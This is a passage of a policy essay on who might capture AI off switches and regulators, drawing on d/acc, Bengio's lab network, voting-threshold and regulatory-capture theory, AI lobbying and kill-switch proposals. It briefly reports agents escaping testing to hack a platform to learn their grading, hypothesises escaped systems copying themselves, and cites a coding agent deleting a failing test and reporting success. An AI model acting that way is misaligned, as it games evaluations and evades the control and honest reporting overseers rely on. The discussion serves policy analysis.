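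This is a good argument against poorly targeted rules, but it does not reduce the power companies already have. Open models partly address that power by giving the public something close to the best AI, as long as somebody keeps paying to train them and giving them away. Even then, a company with a million chips can run far more copies of a model than a university can.

Governments could also use their existing powers to check companies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that a president can make life difficult for a company that resists, for example through permits for the power plants that data centres need. But he was writing in alarm about the government's treatment of Anthropic, and such leverage would be at least as useful to a captor as to an honest official. Opponents of central control would do better to rely on public powers that are hard to turn into a switch, such as disclosure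 duties and competition law, and to accept that a captor could misuse those too, though more slowly and with less effect.

### Harms that happen only once

Liability and resilience both work best when people can learn from mistakes. In the early years of the internet, teenagers brought down major shopping sites, and companies then improved their software. That kind of recovery would not be possible after an engineered pandemic that killed most of the people who would have learned from it, and no company could pay damages on that scale. The journalist Derek Thompson raises a related problem, that AI's dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, so defenders may not know what to prepare for. Kapoor and Narayanan answer this point in their 2026 essay.

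Narayanan and Kapoor reply that resilience includes work done before any harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can guard each of these now. They add that a single failure can defeat restriction too. If one breakthrough makes dangerous models cheap to train, a country that put its effort into keeping them scarce will have no defences.

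Howard goes further, suggesting that if a piece of infrastructure is dangerous enough for an AI to exploit, defenders with equally good AI can find it first. But finding a weakness is much easier than fixing it everywhere. Howard himself says securing every benchtop DNA printer would be "a big job", and an attacker needs only one that the defenders missed.

The delay from a restriction is therefore more valuable than these authors sometimes suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan say that governments should use a few months' delay for hardening, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A short, narrow restriction tied to a hardening plan is compatible with most of what they believe. It would not help against an AI system that escaped human control before release, a danger they regarded as speculative in 2025.

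### Which assumptions have since failed

Howard wrote in 2023 that "we have time", and cited an estimate that the chance of transformative, human-level AI by 2043 was below 1%. That estimate now looks too low. He also held that a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it, so developing one cannot be harmful. But *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how, in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet while OpenAI was still testing them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Ball had anticipated something similar a year earlier, when he argued that developers should remain liable for harms such as a model escaping from testing and defrauding strangers.

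The same incident weakens the claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that an AI system which pursued its instructions too literally would fail early tests, and that its developers would shut it down and redesign it long before it could do serious damage. That claim assumes a system can fail those tests without doing serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more cautious about cyberattacks. In 2025 they wrote that advances in finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, but by May 2026 they expected that AI might upset the balance for a while and that the transition would not be smooth by default.

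In 2023, Howard reported that the best open models were only as good as the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones. They now trail the best commercial models by only months. That has helped proponents of this view, because the smaller gap makes it harder for any government to keep capabilities scarce.

The warning about captors does not depend on any of the failed assumptions. A more capable AI makes a licence or an off switch more valuable to whoever seizes it, so Schneier's and Caplan's arguments grow stronger as AI improves. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as merely a new tool but still concludes that their policies may be right, because defenders cannot safely slow down while their adversaries speed up.

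The claim that society can do without strong controls holds only if hardening keeps pace with AI and people stay in charge of the systems they build. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. In 2025, he and Kapoor accepted that open releases and competition between regulators could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advised governments to pursue both cautiously and to be ready to change course.

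## The view that control should need the consent of several parties

A third group would build strong controls but divide them among parties who do not answer to one another. They accept that the world may one day have to stop AI training, but they don't trust any single government or company with that decision. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, is probably the best known of them.

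### Buterin's distrust of the centre

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin objected to giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping they use it wisely. OpenAI's board, which existed partly to stop the company from taking catastrophic risks, had just provided an example. When it tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, it relied on secret information and refused to explain itself until employees, who sided with Altman, threatened to quit en masse.

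Buterin also thinks AI removes an old limit on tyranny. A despot could oversee only so much, which left people far from the capital some freedom. Software that lets 500 employees serve a hundred million customers might also let a board of five rule a country, with AI reviewing more surveillance footage than any human staff could watch.

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc. The "acc" means acceleration, and the "d" stands for several things, chiefly defence and decentralisation. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers and that work without a central authority, such as air filters and secure software. His model is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade and so help it survive with a weak central government. Much of this resembles the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but Buterin gives more weight to the worst outcomes. In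 2024 he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, says that protective technology should work without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge, because danger often starts at the centre. He points out that governments funded risky virus research that may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. As far as anyone knows, these were mistakes rather than capture, and they don't show that a decentralised system would have done better. His argument about AI is closer to capture, because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster and that a government writing safety rules will exempt its own military by default.

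AI safety researchers raised the objection Buterin found most compelling, that defences could take decades to build while superintelligence might be six years away. He answered that he would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, perhaps with industrial AI chips that run only while three international bodies all keep approving them. He called both measures stopgaps, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what only a supercomputer can do today.

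So d/acc also includes an off switch. Buterin differs from MIRI mainly over who should hold it, and he insists that nobody should be able to use it to stop only some users.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, applies a similar distrust to research. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he expects that regulation will sometimes fail and that someone may build a rogue AI, a powerful system that pursues harmful goals with or without a human's encouragement. Defenders would then need an AI at least as capable, and its builders would have enormous power.

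Bengio therefore wants several democracies to support a network of nonprofit laboratories. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the labs. The labs would share their discoveries with one another, and their only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them and set safety standards. The rules would forbid the labs from using AI for military or economic dominance.

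Bengio rejects leaving control to a single company or government. A company's investors would push it to dominate its market and keep its discoveries to itself. A government might turn the AI on other countries or on its opponents at home. Even a well-run democracy could collapse, and if it alone had the most advanced AI, everyone would be in danger. If several democracies had labs, the remaining ones would have comparable systems. In a statement to US senators, he made the more general point that people who knew how to control AI could still use it to dominate others.

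This protection lasts only while no lab is far ahead. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every lab's AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays fixed, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens, and one sudden breakthrough could let a lab overtake all the others. Bengio relies on sharing to keep the labs level. A captured lab would have a strong reason to stop sharing, or to share everything except the breakthrough. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because Bengio also wants the labs to keep their defensive methods secret from attackers. The labs would therefore have to police one another, and Bengio gives few details of how they would do so.

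In Bengio's proposal, the labs would restrain one another as rivals, each with its own system and able to act without the others' consent. Buterin's proposal requires the consent of all three of its bodies, which raises the question of how many parties should have to agree.

### How many should have to agree

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out the standard answer in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), mainly in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagine a self-interested person choosing a voting rule for a group of N people, before knowing which side of future votes he or she will be on. Let k be the number of people who must agree before the group acts. The person faces two costs:

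- C(k) is the harm the person expects from decisions that others make against his or her interests. It falls as k rises, and it reaches zero when k = N, because the person can then veto anything harmful.
- D(k) is the expected cost of reaching decisions, including the value of good agreements that the group never reaches. It rises with k, slowly at first and then very steeply.

The best rule requires consent from the number of people, k, that minimizes C(k) + D(k). Requiring one more person's consent would then increase the burden of bargaining by at least as much as it reduced harm.

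To show why C is high when k is low, Buchanan and Tullock describe a town where any resident can order street repairs at the taxpayers' expense. Whoever orders a repair gets most of the benefit and pays a small part of the cost, so the town spends far too much on its roads. D rises steeply near unanimity because voters can hold out. If a proposal needs 60 votes out of 100, its backers can replace anyone who asks too much, but if it needs all 100, each voter can demand the whole value of the deal. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, gives the example of zoning rules that let 20% of neighbouring owners block a change. Getting 80% to consent is much easier than getting everyone, since a stubborn owner may not find enough allies to block the change and would then lose any compensation on offer.

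Nothing in Buchanan and Tullock's model favours a simple majority, and they see little reason to prefer a threshold of 51% to one of 49%. They conclude that a group should require something near unanimity for decisions that could take away people's property or rights, but can pass general laws that treat everyone alike with fewer votes, because such laws threaten each person less.

### A council that can halt training

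Suppose nine governments set up a council that can halt all large AI training runs, including their own. The table gives invented costs for one member, in arbitrary units.

| Votes needed | Harm from unwanted halts | Cost of bargaining and delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 5 | 25 | 12 | 37 |
| 7 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 9 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Requiring five votes is best here. If the council can also halt one named country or company, and this triples the harm from unwanted halts, seven votes are best, with a total of 60. If the halt must again cover everyone, but the danger moves so fast that delay does five times as much harm, three votes are best, with a total of 75. A control that can only halt everyone therefore needs fewer keyholders, and can act sooner, than one that can target a particular party.

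The table also shows where this view disagrees with the other two. Suppose this member would lose 60 without a council, because of accidents in uncontrolled training. A council that needs three, five or seven votes is then better than none, but one that needs a single vote or all nine is worse than none. If the loss were 200, every version of the council would be better than none. Bostrom's argument amounts to a high estimate of the loss from going without control, and Howard's to high estimates in the harm column.

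The model fits such a council imperfectly, because Buchanan and Tullock assume that everyone affected has a vote. Unanimity eliminates the harm only for the nine members. All nine could agree to stop a tenth country's AI, or to exempt their own militaries from the halt, and the people harmed would have no veto.

Failing to act can also harm people. The political scientist Rae (1975) argued in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that no decision rule can make people invulnerable to others' authority. If a company is training a dangerous system and one council member vetoes the halt, that member imposes the danger on the other eight. Buchanan and Tullock would count the missed halt as a decision-making cost, like the time spent in meetings. But a captor may want the halt to be blocked. Each extra vote the council requires makes it harder for a captor to use the mechanism selectively, but easier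 for it to exempt itself.

### Vetoes, collusion and unequal power

Buying one veto is cheaper than buying a majority. Rae quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning, in *The Federalist 22*, about an ally that wants the United States to keep fighting when the United States needs peace. If peace requires more than a majority, the ally can block it by bribing fewer people. Eighteenth-century Poland was an extreme case, since a single member of parliament could block all of a session's laws and foreign powers paid members to do so. An AI company that feared a halt might need to win over only one small government to prevent it.

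Emergencies make the problem worse, because a captured member can block action by delaying it, without having to defend a veto openly. It can ask for more evidence or another round of consultations. If an escaped AI system is copying itself onto new machines every hour, a few days of reasonable-sounding questions would be enough to prevent a timely response.

A captor who wants to misuse the halt has to win over more members, but this gives little protection if the members tend to fail for the same reasons. Nine governments that rely on the same company for their AI, or on the same agency to assess how dangerous a system is, could all approve a bad halt without anyone taking a bribe. Members could also share an interest in misusing their control. The two-member Council in MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would not protect other countries if the United States and China agreed to keep advanced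 AI for themselves.

The strongest states may also refuse to join as equals. Buchanan and Tullock admit that their model fails in this case. People accept fair rules when they don't know whether they will win or lose under them, and a dominant group that knows it will win has no economic reason to give others an equal say. The great powers of 1945 would not join the United Nations without vetoes in its Security Council. In February 2022, Russia used its veto to block a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine.

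Buterin wants limits on AI to apply equally to everyone. He rejects a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should first win a decisive lead in AI and then make China accept limits. If powerful states refuse, Buterin's main answer is that others should do the hard work of persuading them. The economists' model suggests that a country that leads today may accept equal limits if it fears being behind in a few years, so the best time to negotiate is while the lead could still change hands.

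### Mixed keyholders, safe defaults and short halts

One way to stop keyholders from failing together is to choose different kinds of body from different countries, such as a court, a scientific academy and a rival government's safety agency. A threat that works on a minister may not work on a foreign judge. Buterin's proposal applies a version of this by requiring at least one of its three bodies to have no military ties.

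Variety among the parties makes agreement harder, though. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to bargain more stubbornly with partners they know less well, and to have more to fear from them. They therefore conclude that a divided society should decide fewer things collectively. A mixed AI council would likewise do better with one narrow power, such as pausing the largest training runs, than with authority over research, licensing and inspections as well. Its members would also need a shared record of incidents. Rost found that because each American state makes its own choices about sentencing software, the courts' use of it is hard to disable or corrupt as a whole, but nobody tracks how well it works across the country.

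The council's founders can also decide what happens when its members disagree. Critics of supermajority rules say the rules favour the status quo, because a minority that likes things as they are can block any change. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, reply that critics then need some standard other than agreement for judging which changes are legitimate. The founders of a new council have an unusual advantage because they can choose the status quo. They could let training continue unless enough members vote to stop it, or stop large runs unless enough members keep approving them.

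Stopping by default is safer against a dangerous developer with an ally on the council. But if approval must be unanimous, it lets any one member demand a favour each time approval comes due. An all-or-nothing rule discourages this, because a member that withholds approval also stops its own training. It would not discourage a country with little AI of its own, which would lose almost nothing by holding up everyone else's. The case for stopping by default is strongest for new training runs, because a developer can resume a paused run but may never recapture an escaped system. It is much weaker for models already in use, because hospitals and power companies may depend on them.

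Short halts reduce the harm from pausing wrongly or failing to pause. Any three of the nine members might be able to pause large training runs for three days, with five votes needed to extend the pause to a month and seven to extend it beyond that. This follows Buchanan and Tullock's advice to match the voting rule to the possible harm, and it lets the council act while members are still debating. The same three members should not be able to call one pause after another, so a second pause would need new evidence or another member's vote.

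This arrangement suits a brief emergency better than a danger that lasts for decades. Each time a long halt comes up for renewal, a captor who controls three members could end it by denying it the seven votes it needs. The founders could instead let a long halt continue until seven members vote to lift it, but then three captured members could keep it in place indefinitely.

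## Whether companies or governments are the likelier captors

Anyone who designs such a council needs to know who is likely to try to capture its members. A company would have to persuade or pay them, whereas a government could often appoint them. Political scientists have mostly studied capture by governments, and few scholars compare it with capture by companies.

### How a small industry outbids the public

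The best-known theory of capture by companies comes from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the economist George Stigler. He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Companies lack the state's power to compel people, but an industry can use that power to get subsidies, shut out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices.

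Shutting out competitors is often worth more to an industry than cash. American oil refiners persuaded the government to limit imports of foreign oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. Stigler reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as much, but a cash subsidy would have drawn in new refiners seeking a share. Government licences also keep newcomers out effectively. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

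The public puts up with this because each person loses so little. Five billion dollars a year was about $25 for each American at the time, and for most people, learning how oil quotas worked would have taken more time and effort than $25 was worth. Voters also could not vote on the quotas separately, because they had to choose a representative who would also decide on farm subsidies, airports and navy shipyards. The refiners had enough at stake to pay for the campaign of anyone who supported them and to work against anyone who didn't.

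An industry finds it harder to capture its regulator when its opponents are organised, and those opponents are often another industry. In the early 1930s, railways losing business to trucks backed state limits on truck weights. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Ball expects something similar with AI, because AI threatens the income of schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies. Any of these groups might try to turn an AI regulator against the whole industry.

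Stigler's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. He predicted that states would license an occupation earlier if it had more members and if those members were concentrated in cities, and tested this on 11 occupations, including barbers and dentists. More than half of the relationships he estimated were not statistically significant, and he said that the results were not robust. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses.

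The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. Even a rule that makes people safer can favour large companies, because they can more easily afford to comply. Many small American banks closed or merged after the financial reforms of 2010. A licence for frontier AI could likewise protect both the public and the biggest developers, so a company's support for a licence is poor evidence that the licence is bad.

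### The price of a regulator's silence

Stigler said little about why a regulator would go along with an industry. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled that choice in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a legislature pays a firm for a service without knowing whether the firm's costs are high or low. A regulator sometimes finds proof that they are low, which it can hide but not forge. If the regulator hides the proof, the firm collects the payment meant for a high-cost firm and keeps the difference.

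Let R be what the firm gains from the regulator's silence. Paying for that silence is inefficient, since cash bribes risk prison and a firm may have to use roundabout favours, such as a job years later. Suppose each dollar of benefit to the regulator costs the firm 1 + λ dollars. The firm can then offer at most R / (1 + λ). The legislature prevents the bribe if it pays the regulator a reward, s, for producing the proof, where

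s ≥ R / (1 + λ).

For example, suppose the legislature pays $100 million for a service that a low-cost firm can provide for $60 million. R is the $40 million difference. If the firm must spend $4 to give the regulator a dollar's worth of favours (λ = 3), the regulator can get at most $10 million, so a reward of $10 million is enough to prevent the bribe.

Few legislatures would pay an official that much. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the legislature should also reduce R, by tying the firm's payment more closely to the costs it reports. If R falls to $12 million, a $3 million reward is enough. But the firm then keeps less of any savings it makes, so it has less reason to cut costs.

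In AI, the hidden fact might be a failed safety test. If an inspector's silence lets a developer release a model worth $2 billion in profit, the reward would have to be $500 million at the same λ. If ten inspectors each hold the proof and any one of them can publish it, the developer has to bribe all ten, so the reward needed for each drops to $50 million. That is still far more than any inspector earns, so the developer's gain from hiding a bad result also has to fall, for instance through heavy fines when the danger is discovered later.

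A ruling party can also reward officials for silence, and it is better placed to do so than a company. It can lawfully promote a helpful official and block the career of an unhelpful one at the taxpayer's expense, so its λ is close to zero, or even negative. It may also control the reward s, in which case nobody is left to offer the official more. Laffont and Tirole's solution depends on a legislature that wants to know the truth.

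### What counts as capture

Critics of a regulation often call it captured when they have shown only that companies like it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), ask for three kinds of evidence:

1. A defensible account of what the public interest requires in the case.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action by the industry, with the intention of causing the shift, that could plausibly have caused it.

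A regulator and an industry may agree because both are right or because both are making the same mistake. Without the third kind of evidence, nobody can distinguish these cases from capture.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new agency. Under weak capture, companies reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off with it. By the capture test, a weakly captured control still provides some protection, so if most capture is weak, the right response is usually to repair the control. Howard's argument against AI licences depends on capture being strong.

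Carpenter adds that companies can capture an agency to weaken it. The airlines in Stigler's account wanted a strict regulator that kept others out, whereas a company that wants to be left alone would prefer one that has few staff and often misses deadlines. This kind of capture is closer to self-exemption.

Some firms go further and buy the laws themselves. In *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (2000), Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann used a 1999 survey of managers in 22 formerly communist countries to measure how much firms' business was affected when others paid for parliamentary votes, presidential decrees, court rulings and similar decisions. Across six kinds of purchase, an average of 41% of firms in Azerbaijan and 32% in Russia reported a significant effect, compared with 7% in Hungary. The average for all the countries was 20%.

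Newer private firms were more likely to buy laws, while large old firms with ties to the state often had influence without paying for it. The survey measured how managers felt the effects of these deals, so it cannot show how many laws firms bought.

Two of the lowest scores came from Uzbekistan (6%) and Belarus (8%), both dictatorships. Firms there had little chance of capturing a state that already controlled most of the economy. A low rate of capture by companies can therefore mean either that the government is honest or that it leaves companies no influence to buy. Stigler had expected something like this when he wrote that a party without effective rivals could charge industries more for favourable laws.

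### Politicians who expect to lose

Political scientists start from the politicians who create an agency. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), Terry Moe argued that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective". In his account, a winning party knows its opponents will one day run whatever it builds, so it protects the agency from future politicians with detailed rules, fixed terms for officials and limits on discretion. The winners also usually need some of their opponents' votes, which lets the opponents shape the design to make the agency weaker.

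The American workplace safety law of 1970 is one of his cases. Unions wanted the Labor Department, which they trusted, to be in charge, and business groups feared that. The compromise let the department write rules and inspect workplaces, but gave appeals to a separate commission and research to another department. By the capture test, this arrangement has some merit because no single official controls all of it, but it also gives everyone involved more chances to delay.

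Rui de Figueiredo (2002) showed in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* that electoral uncertainty leads politicians to insulate agencies mainly when their party expects to be out of power most of the time. Moe's argument suggests that they will do so whenever the next election is uncertain, but insulation also binds the party that creates it, so a strong party would be giving up control that it expects to use.

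Suppose a party gains 10 in each year that it steers an agency and loses 10 in each year that its rival does, while an insulated agency is worth a steady 2. A party that expects to govern 70% of the time gets an average of 7 − 3 = 4 a year from an agency it can steer, so it keeps control. A party that expects to govern 40% of the time gets 4 − 6 = −2, so it insulates the agency. With these numbers, a party prefers insulation when it expects to govern less than 60% of the time.

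Parties that expect to stay in power, including any that plan to do so by unfair means, have the least reason to insulate an AI off switch from capture. Legislators who want this insulation should therefore pass it while the next election looks closely contested.

Politicians do try to use agencies against their opponents. In September 1972, President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of people who supported Nixon's election rival and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury Secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Nixon could have dismissed both men, so the attempt failed because of their character. Popper made this point when he compared institutions to fortresses, which need good garrisons as well as good design.

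### How researchers have studied AI companies

Most of the evidence specific to AI concerns companies. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. In 15 of the interviews, experts said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda, meaning which problems officials think about. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and companies' control of information in 9. The experts worried mainly that AI would go unregulated, or that the rules would be weak or favour some goals over others.

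That is nearly the opposite of Stigler's airline example, and closer to the kind of capture that weakens an agency. The interviews took place before AI companies began funding rival political groups on a large scale, so they describe a quieter period.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to catalogue the methods. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news stories, and from these and earlier research the team built a list of 27 mechanisms in five groups. It includes lobbying, bribery, sponsoring research and "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of safety without doing much about it. The team then applied the list to 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over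 the EU's AI Act.

The articles contained 249 instances of the mechanisms. Attempts to shape public debate were common, as were cases of companies breaking existing laws or stretching their meaning. In 49 articles, someone offered a justification for light regulation, most often that regulation stifles innovation. The articles also included ten prominent cases of people moving between government and the companies it regulates, six of them in the United States. In four of the ten, the official still held a stake in a company while in office.

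Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The researchers in the forum had collected articles about capture, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of how often lobbying happens. The 3% figure may also be misleading, because most lobbying never makes the news.

The categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each article independently, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped cases where the evidence didn't persuade them both. This made the final labeling more careful, but another team might well have counted differently.

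Much of what the study counted would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that breaks copyright law or exaggerates what its product can do has not necessarily changed a regulator's behaviour. Birhane and colleagues say that their results cannot show whether any of the mechanisms affected regulation. Interviews cannot show this either, since experts may be wrong about which meetings changed a minister's mind. Both studies were also designed to find influence by companies and would barely detect a government that bullied a regulator into punishing a critic, so neither can show that companies are the likelier captors.

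### Sincere campaigners and self-interested companies

A company that wants a regulation can gain from allies who want it for better reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after American bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they removed legal competition for a day. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI, arguing that safety campaigners supply the moral case for strict rules while large developers help write rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. R Street thinks the developers have a strong motive, because competition has cut the price of AI of a given quality by about 80% since 2023.

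Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues against the cruder claim that companies invented the danger. Many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Researchers without company ties are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it does not settle whether the resulting rules would favour large companies. Yandle's theory applies just as well when the Baptists are sincere, and even when the bootleggers share their beliefs.

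In February 2026, Anthropic said it would give $20 million to a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited amounts on American elections) focused on AI safety and regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) reports that a rival super PAC backed by OpenAI had already raised more than $125 million. Stigler's model fits this case poorly because the industry's leading companies were funding opposite sides. Even so, two companies still have a large say in what each side asks for.

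The argument over Anthropic sharpened in the autumn, after someone leaked a federal AI bill the company had drafted. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended it in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill, that Anthropic had shown the draft to only a few congressional offices, and that it left out some of what the company wants in law.

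On 18 November, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its own safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The center also says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills and that in February it dropped a commitment to pause development on its own if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). About 430 people had signed the statement by the next evening (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*).

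The signatories include the heads of MIRI and ControlAI, and also Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. If Anthropic has captured the safety movement, the capture does not extend to MIRI and ControlAI, two of the movement's best-known groups. The list is not evidence of how free other groups feel to criticise the company, since groups that depend on its money or goodwill would be the least likely to sign. Some signatories, including Igor Babuschkin, who runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, also have their own business interests.

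By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the draft bill was an attempt at influence and not yet capture. Anthropic acted, and a critic can argue that overriding state laws would harm the public. But a draft doesn't change policy, and Cimino's account of the company's intentions differs from the coalition's. If Congress passed a similar bill, the test would be to compare the new federal law with the state laws it replaced. The same test would apply to OpenAI's allies if they defeated a bill.

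### Guarding against both at once

Companies almost certainly try to influence regulators more often than governments try to misuse them, because there are many companies, lobbying is legal and their profits depend on it. But a government that tries faces fewer obstacles, since it may already appoint the officials, pay them and write their instructions. The likely harms also differ. The experts in the 2024 interviews feared that companies would leave AI with weak rules, which reduces surviving protection. A captured government is more likely to aim a control at its opponents, which increases the captor's gain.

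The usual defences against capture by governments and by companies conflict with each other. Insulation, such as fixed terms and separate funding, makes it harder for a president to order an agency to attack a rival, though American courts decide how much insulation Congress may grant. But an insulated agency still needs information, expert staff and later jobs for its officials, and the industry can provide all three. An AI agency would be especially dependent on the industry, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does.

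The Civil Aeronautics Board was insulated in this way, and its members protected the existing airlines for four decades, until elected politicians intervened. President Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn its chairman in 1977, Kahn began opening routes to competition, and Congress passed a law the next year that phased out the board's control over routes and fares. Political control worked well here, but the same power of appointment would let a worse president choose a chairman who grounded a political opponent's airline. Political control also does not protect against an industry that has already won over the president.

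Some safeguards work against both companies and politicians. Narrowing what an agency may do reduces R, the gain from corrupting it. An agency that can only pause all developers or none, for example, is of little use to anyone who wants to stop a single competitor or critic. Narrow powers do less to prevent inaction, because a developer that wants no pause at all can still gain a great deal from a friendly regulator.

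Recording contacts also helps against inaction. Since 1998, American law has barred the president and the president's staff from asking the tax agency to audit a particular taxpayer or to stop an audit, and any tax official who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. An AI agency could have a similar rule that also covered companies, requiring officials to report every private approach about a particular model, including requests to leave it alone. The inspector who received the reports should not answer to the agency's head or the ruling party, because otherwise a captor could ignore them.

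Agencies also need money and knowledge that neither side controls. A levy on developers, at a rate fixed in law, would fund the agency without annual budget requests or voluntary contributions from companies. Wei and his colleagues recommended building technical expertise in government and civil society so that officials could check what companies tell them. Texas goes further in insurance, where a public counsel with its own staff argues for consumers before the state regulator. This gives a dispersed public the organised representation that Stigler thought it lacked. However, the governor appoints the counsel, so the arrangement protects much better against insurers than against a governor.

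Stigler thought it pointless to preach to regulators who served the industry, and wanted to change what they were rewarded for. One way is to bar officials from working for any company they have regulated, or for a political campaign, for a few years after they leave. Fewer experts will take the job as a result, and the loss could be severe in AI, where developers pay far more than governments. Paying officials through the waiting period would reduce the problem.

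None of this works well if the company and the government are effectively the same captor. An official who owns part of an AI developer has both a company's motive and a government's powers, and may know what the company wants without contacting anyone. Such officials should have to sell their stakes before they can use a control over AI, and the rule should also cover presidents and ministers who can give them orders.

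## Whether a remote shutdown can be kept from being used selectively

An official who owns no shares in any AI company may still have political reasons to shut one down. How much harm the official can do depends largely on how narrowly a shutdown can be targeted. Some proposals would let a government cut off one person's account, while others would stop every large AI chip in the world at once.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security stop large AI systems, could be used very selectively. So could a plan that California published in November 2026. Chip designers have proposed operating licences that an authority could refuse to a particular chip. Buterin's scheme is much less selective, because all his chips would need the same three signatures to run.

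| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's plan | Operating licences | Buterin's signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree to a stop? | One secretary | State officials | The licensing authority | Any one of three bodies |
| Can they aim it? | Yes, at one user | Yes, at one user | Yes, at one chip | No |
| Can outsiders see it? | Partly, through a report to Congress | Partly, through the courts | Only if the authority publishes refusals | Yes, because every chip stops |
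| Does it end? | When the Secretary or a court lifts it | When a court lifts it | When the authority renews the licence | When all three sign again |
| What if the holder won't use it? | The company can still act | The company can still act, under a plan that someone has checked | Nothing else stops the chip | Either of the other two can act |

### A secretary's order against one account

Besides a full shutdown, the U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a large developer to be able to suspend a single "account, user, or use pattern". The Secretary could choose the user on broad grounds, including a risk that the user will cause a serious incident, break a law or break the company's terms of service.

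The bill lets the Secretary give such an order only after a "covered incident" has happened, and the response must be proportionate to it. Some covered incidents are grave, such as unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Others could be trivial, since the bill also counts any case where a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that quietly deletes a failing test and reports success arguably qualifies.

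Suppose a Secretary who wants to hurt a newspaper waits for a minor incident at the company that supplies its AI tools. The Secretary then orders the company to suspend the newspaper's account on the grounds that the newspaper might break the terms of service. A judge would probably call this disproportionate if the newspaper had nothing to do with the incident. But under the bill, only the company can petition the Secretary or challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The newspaper would have to sue under some other law, such as the First Amendment.

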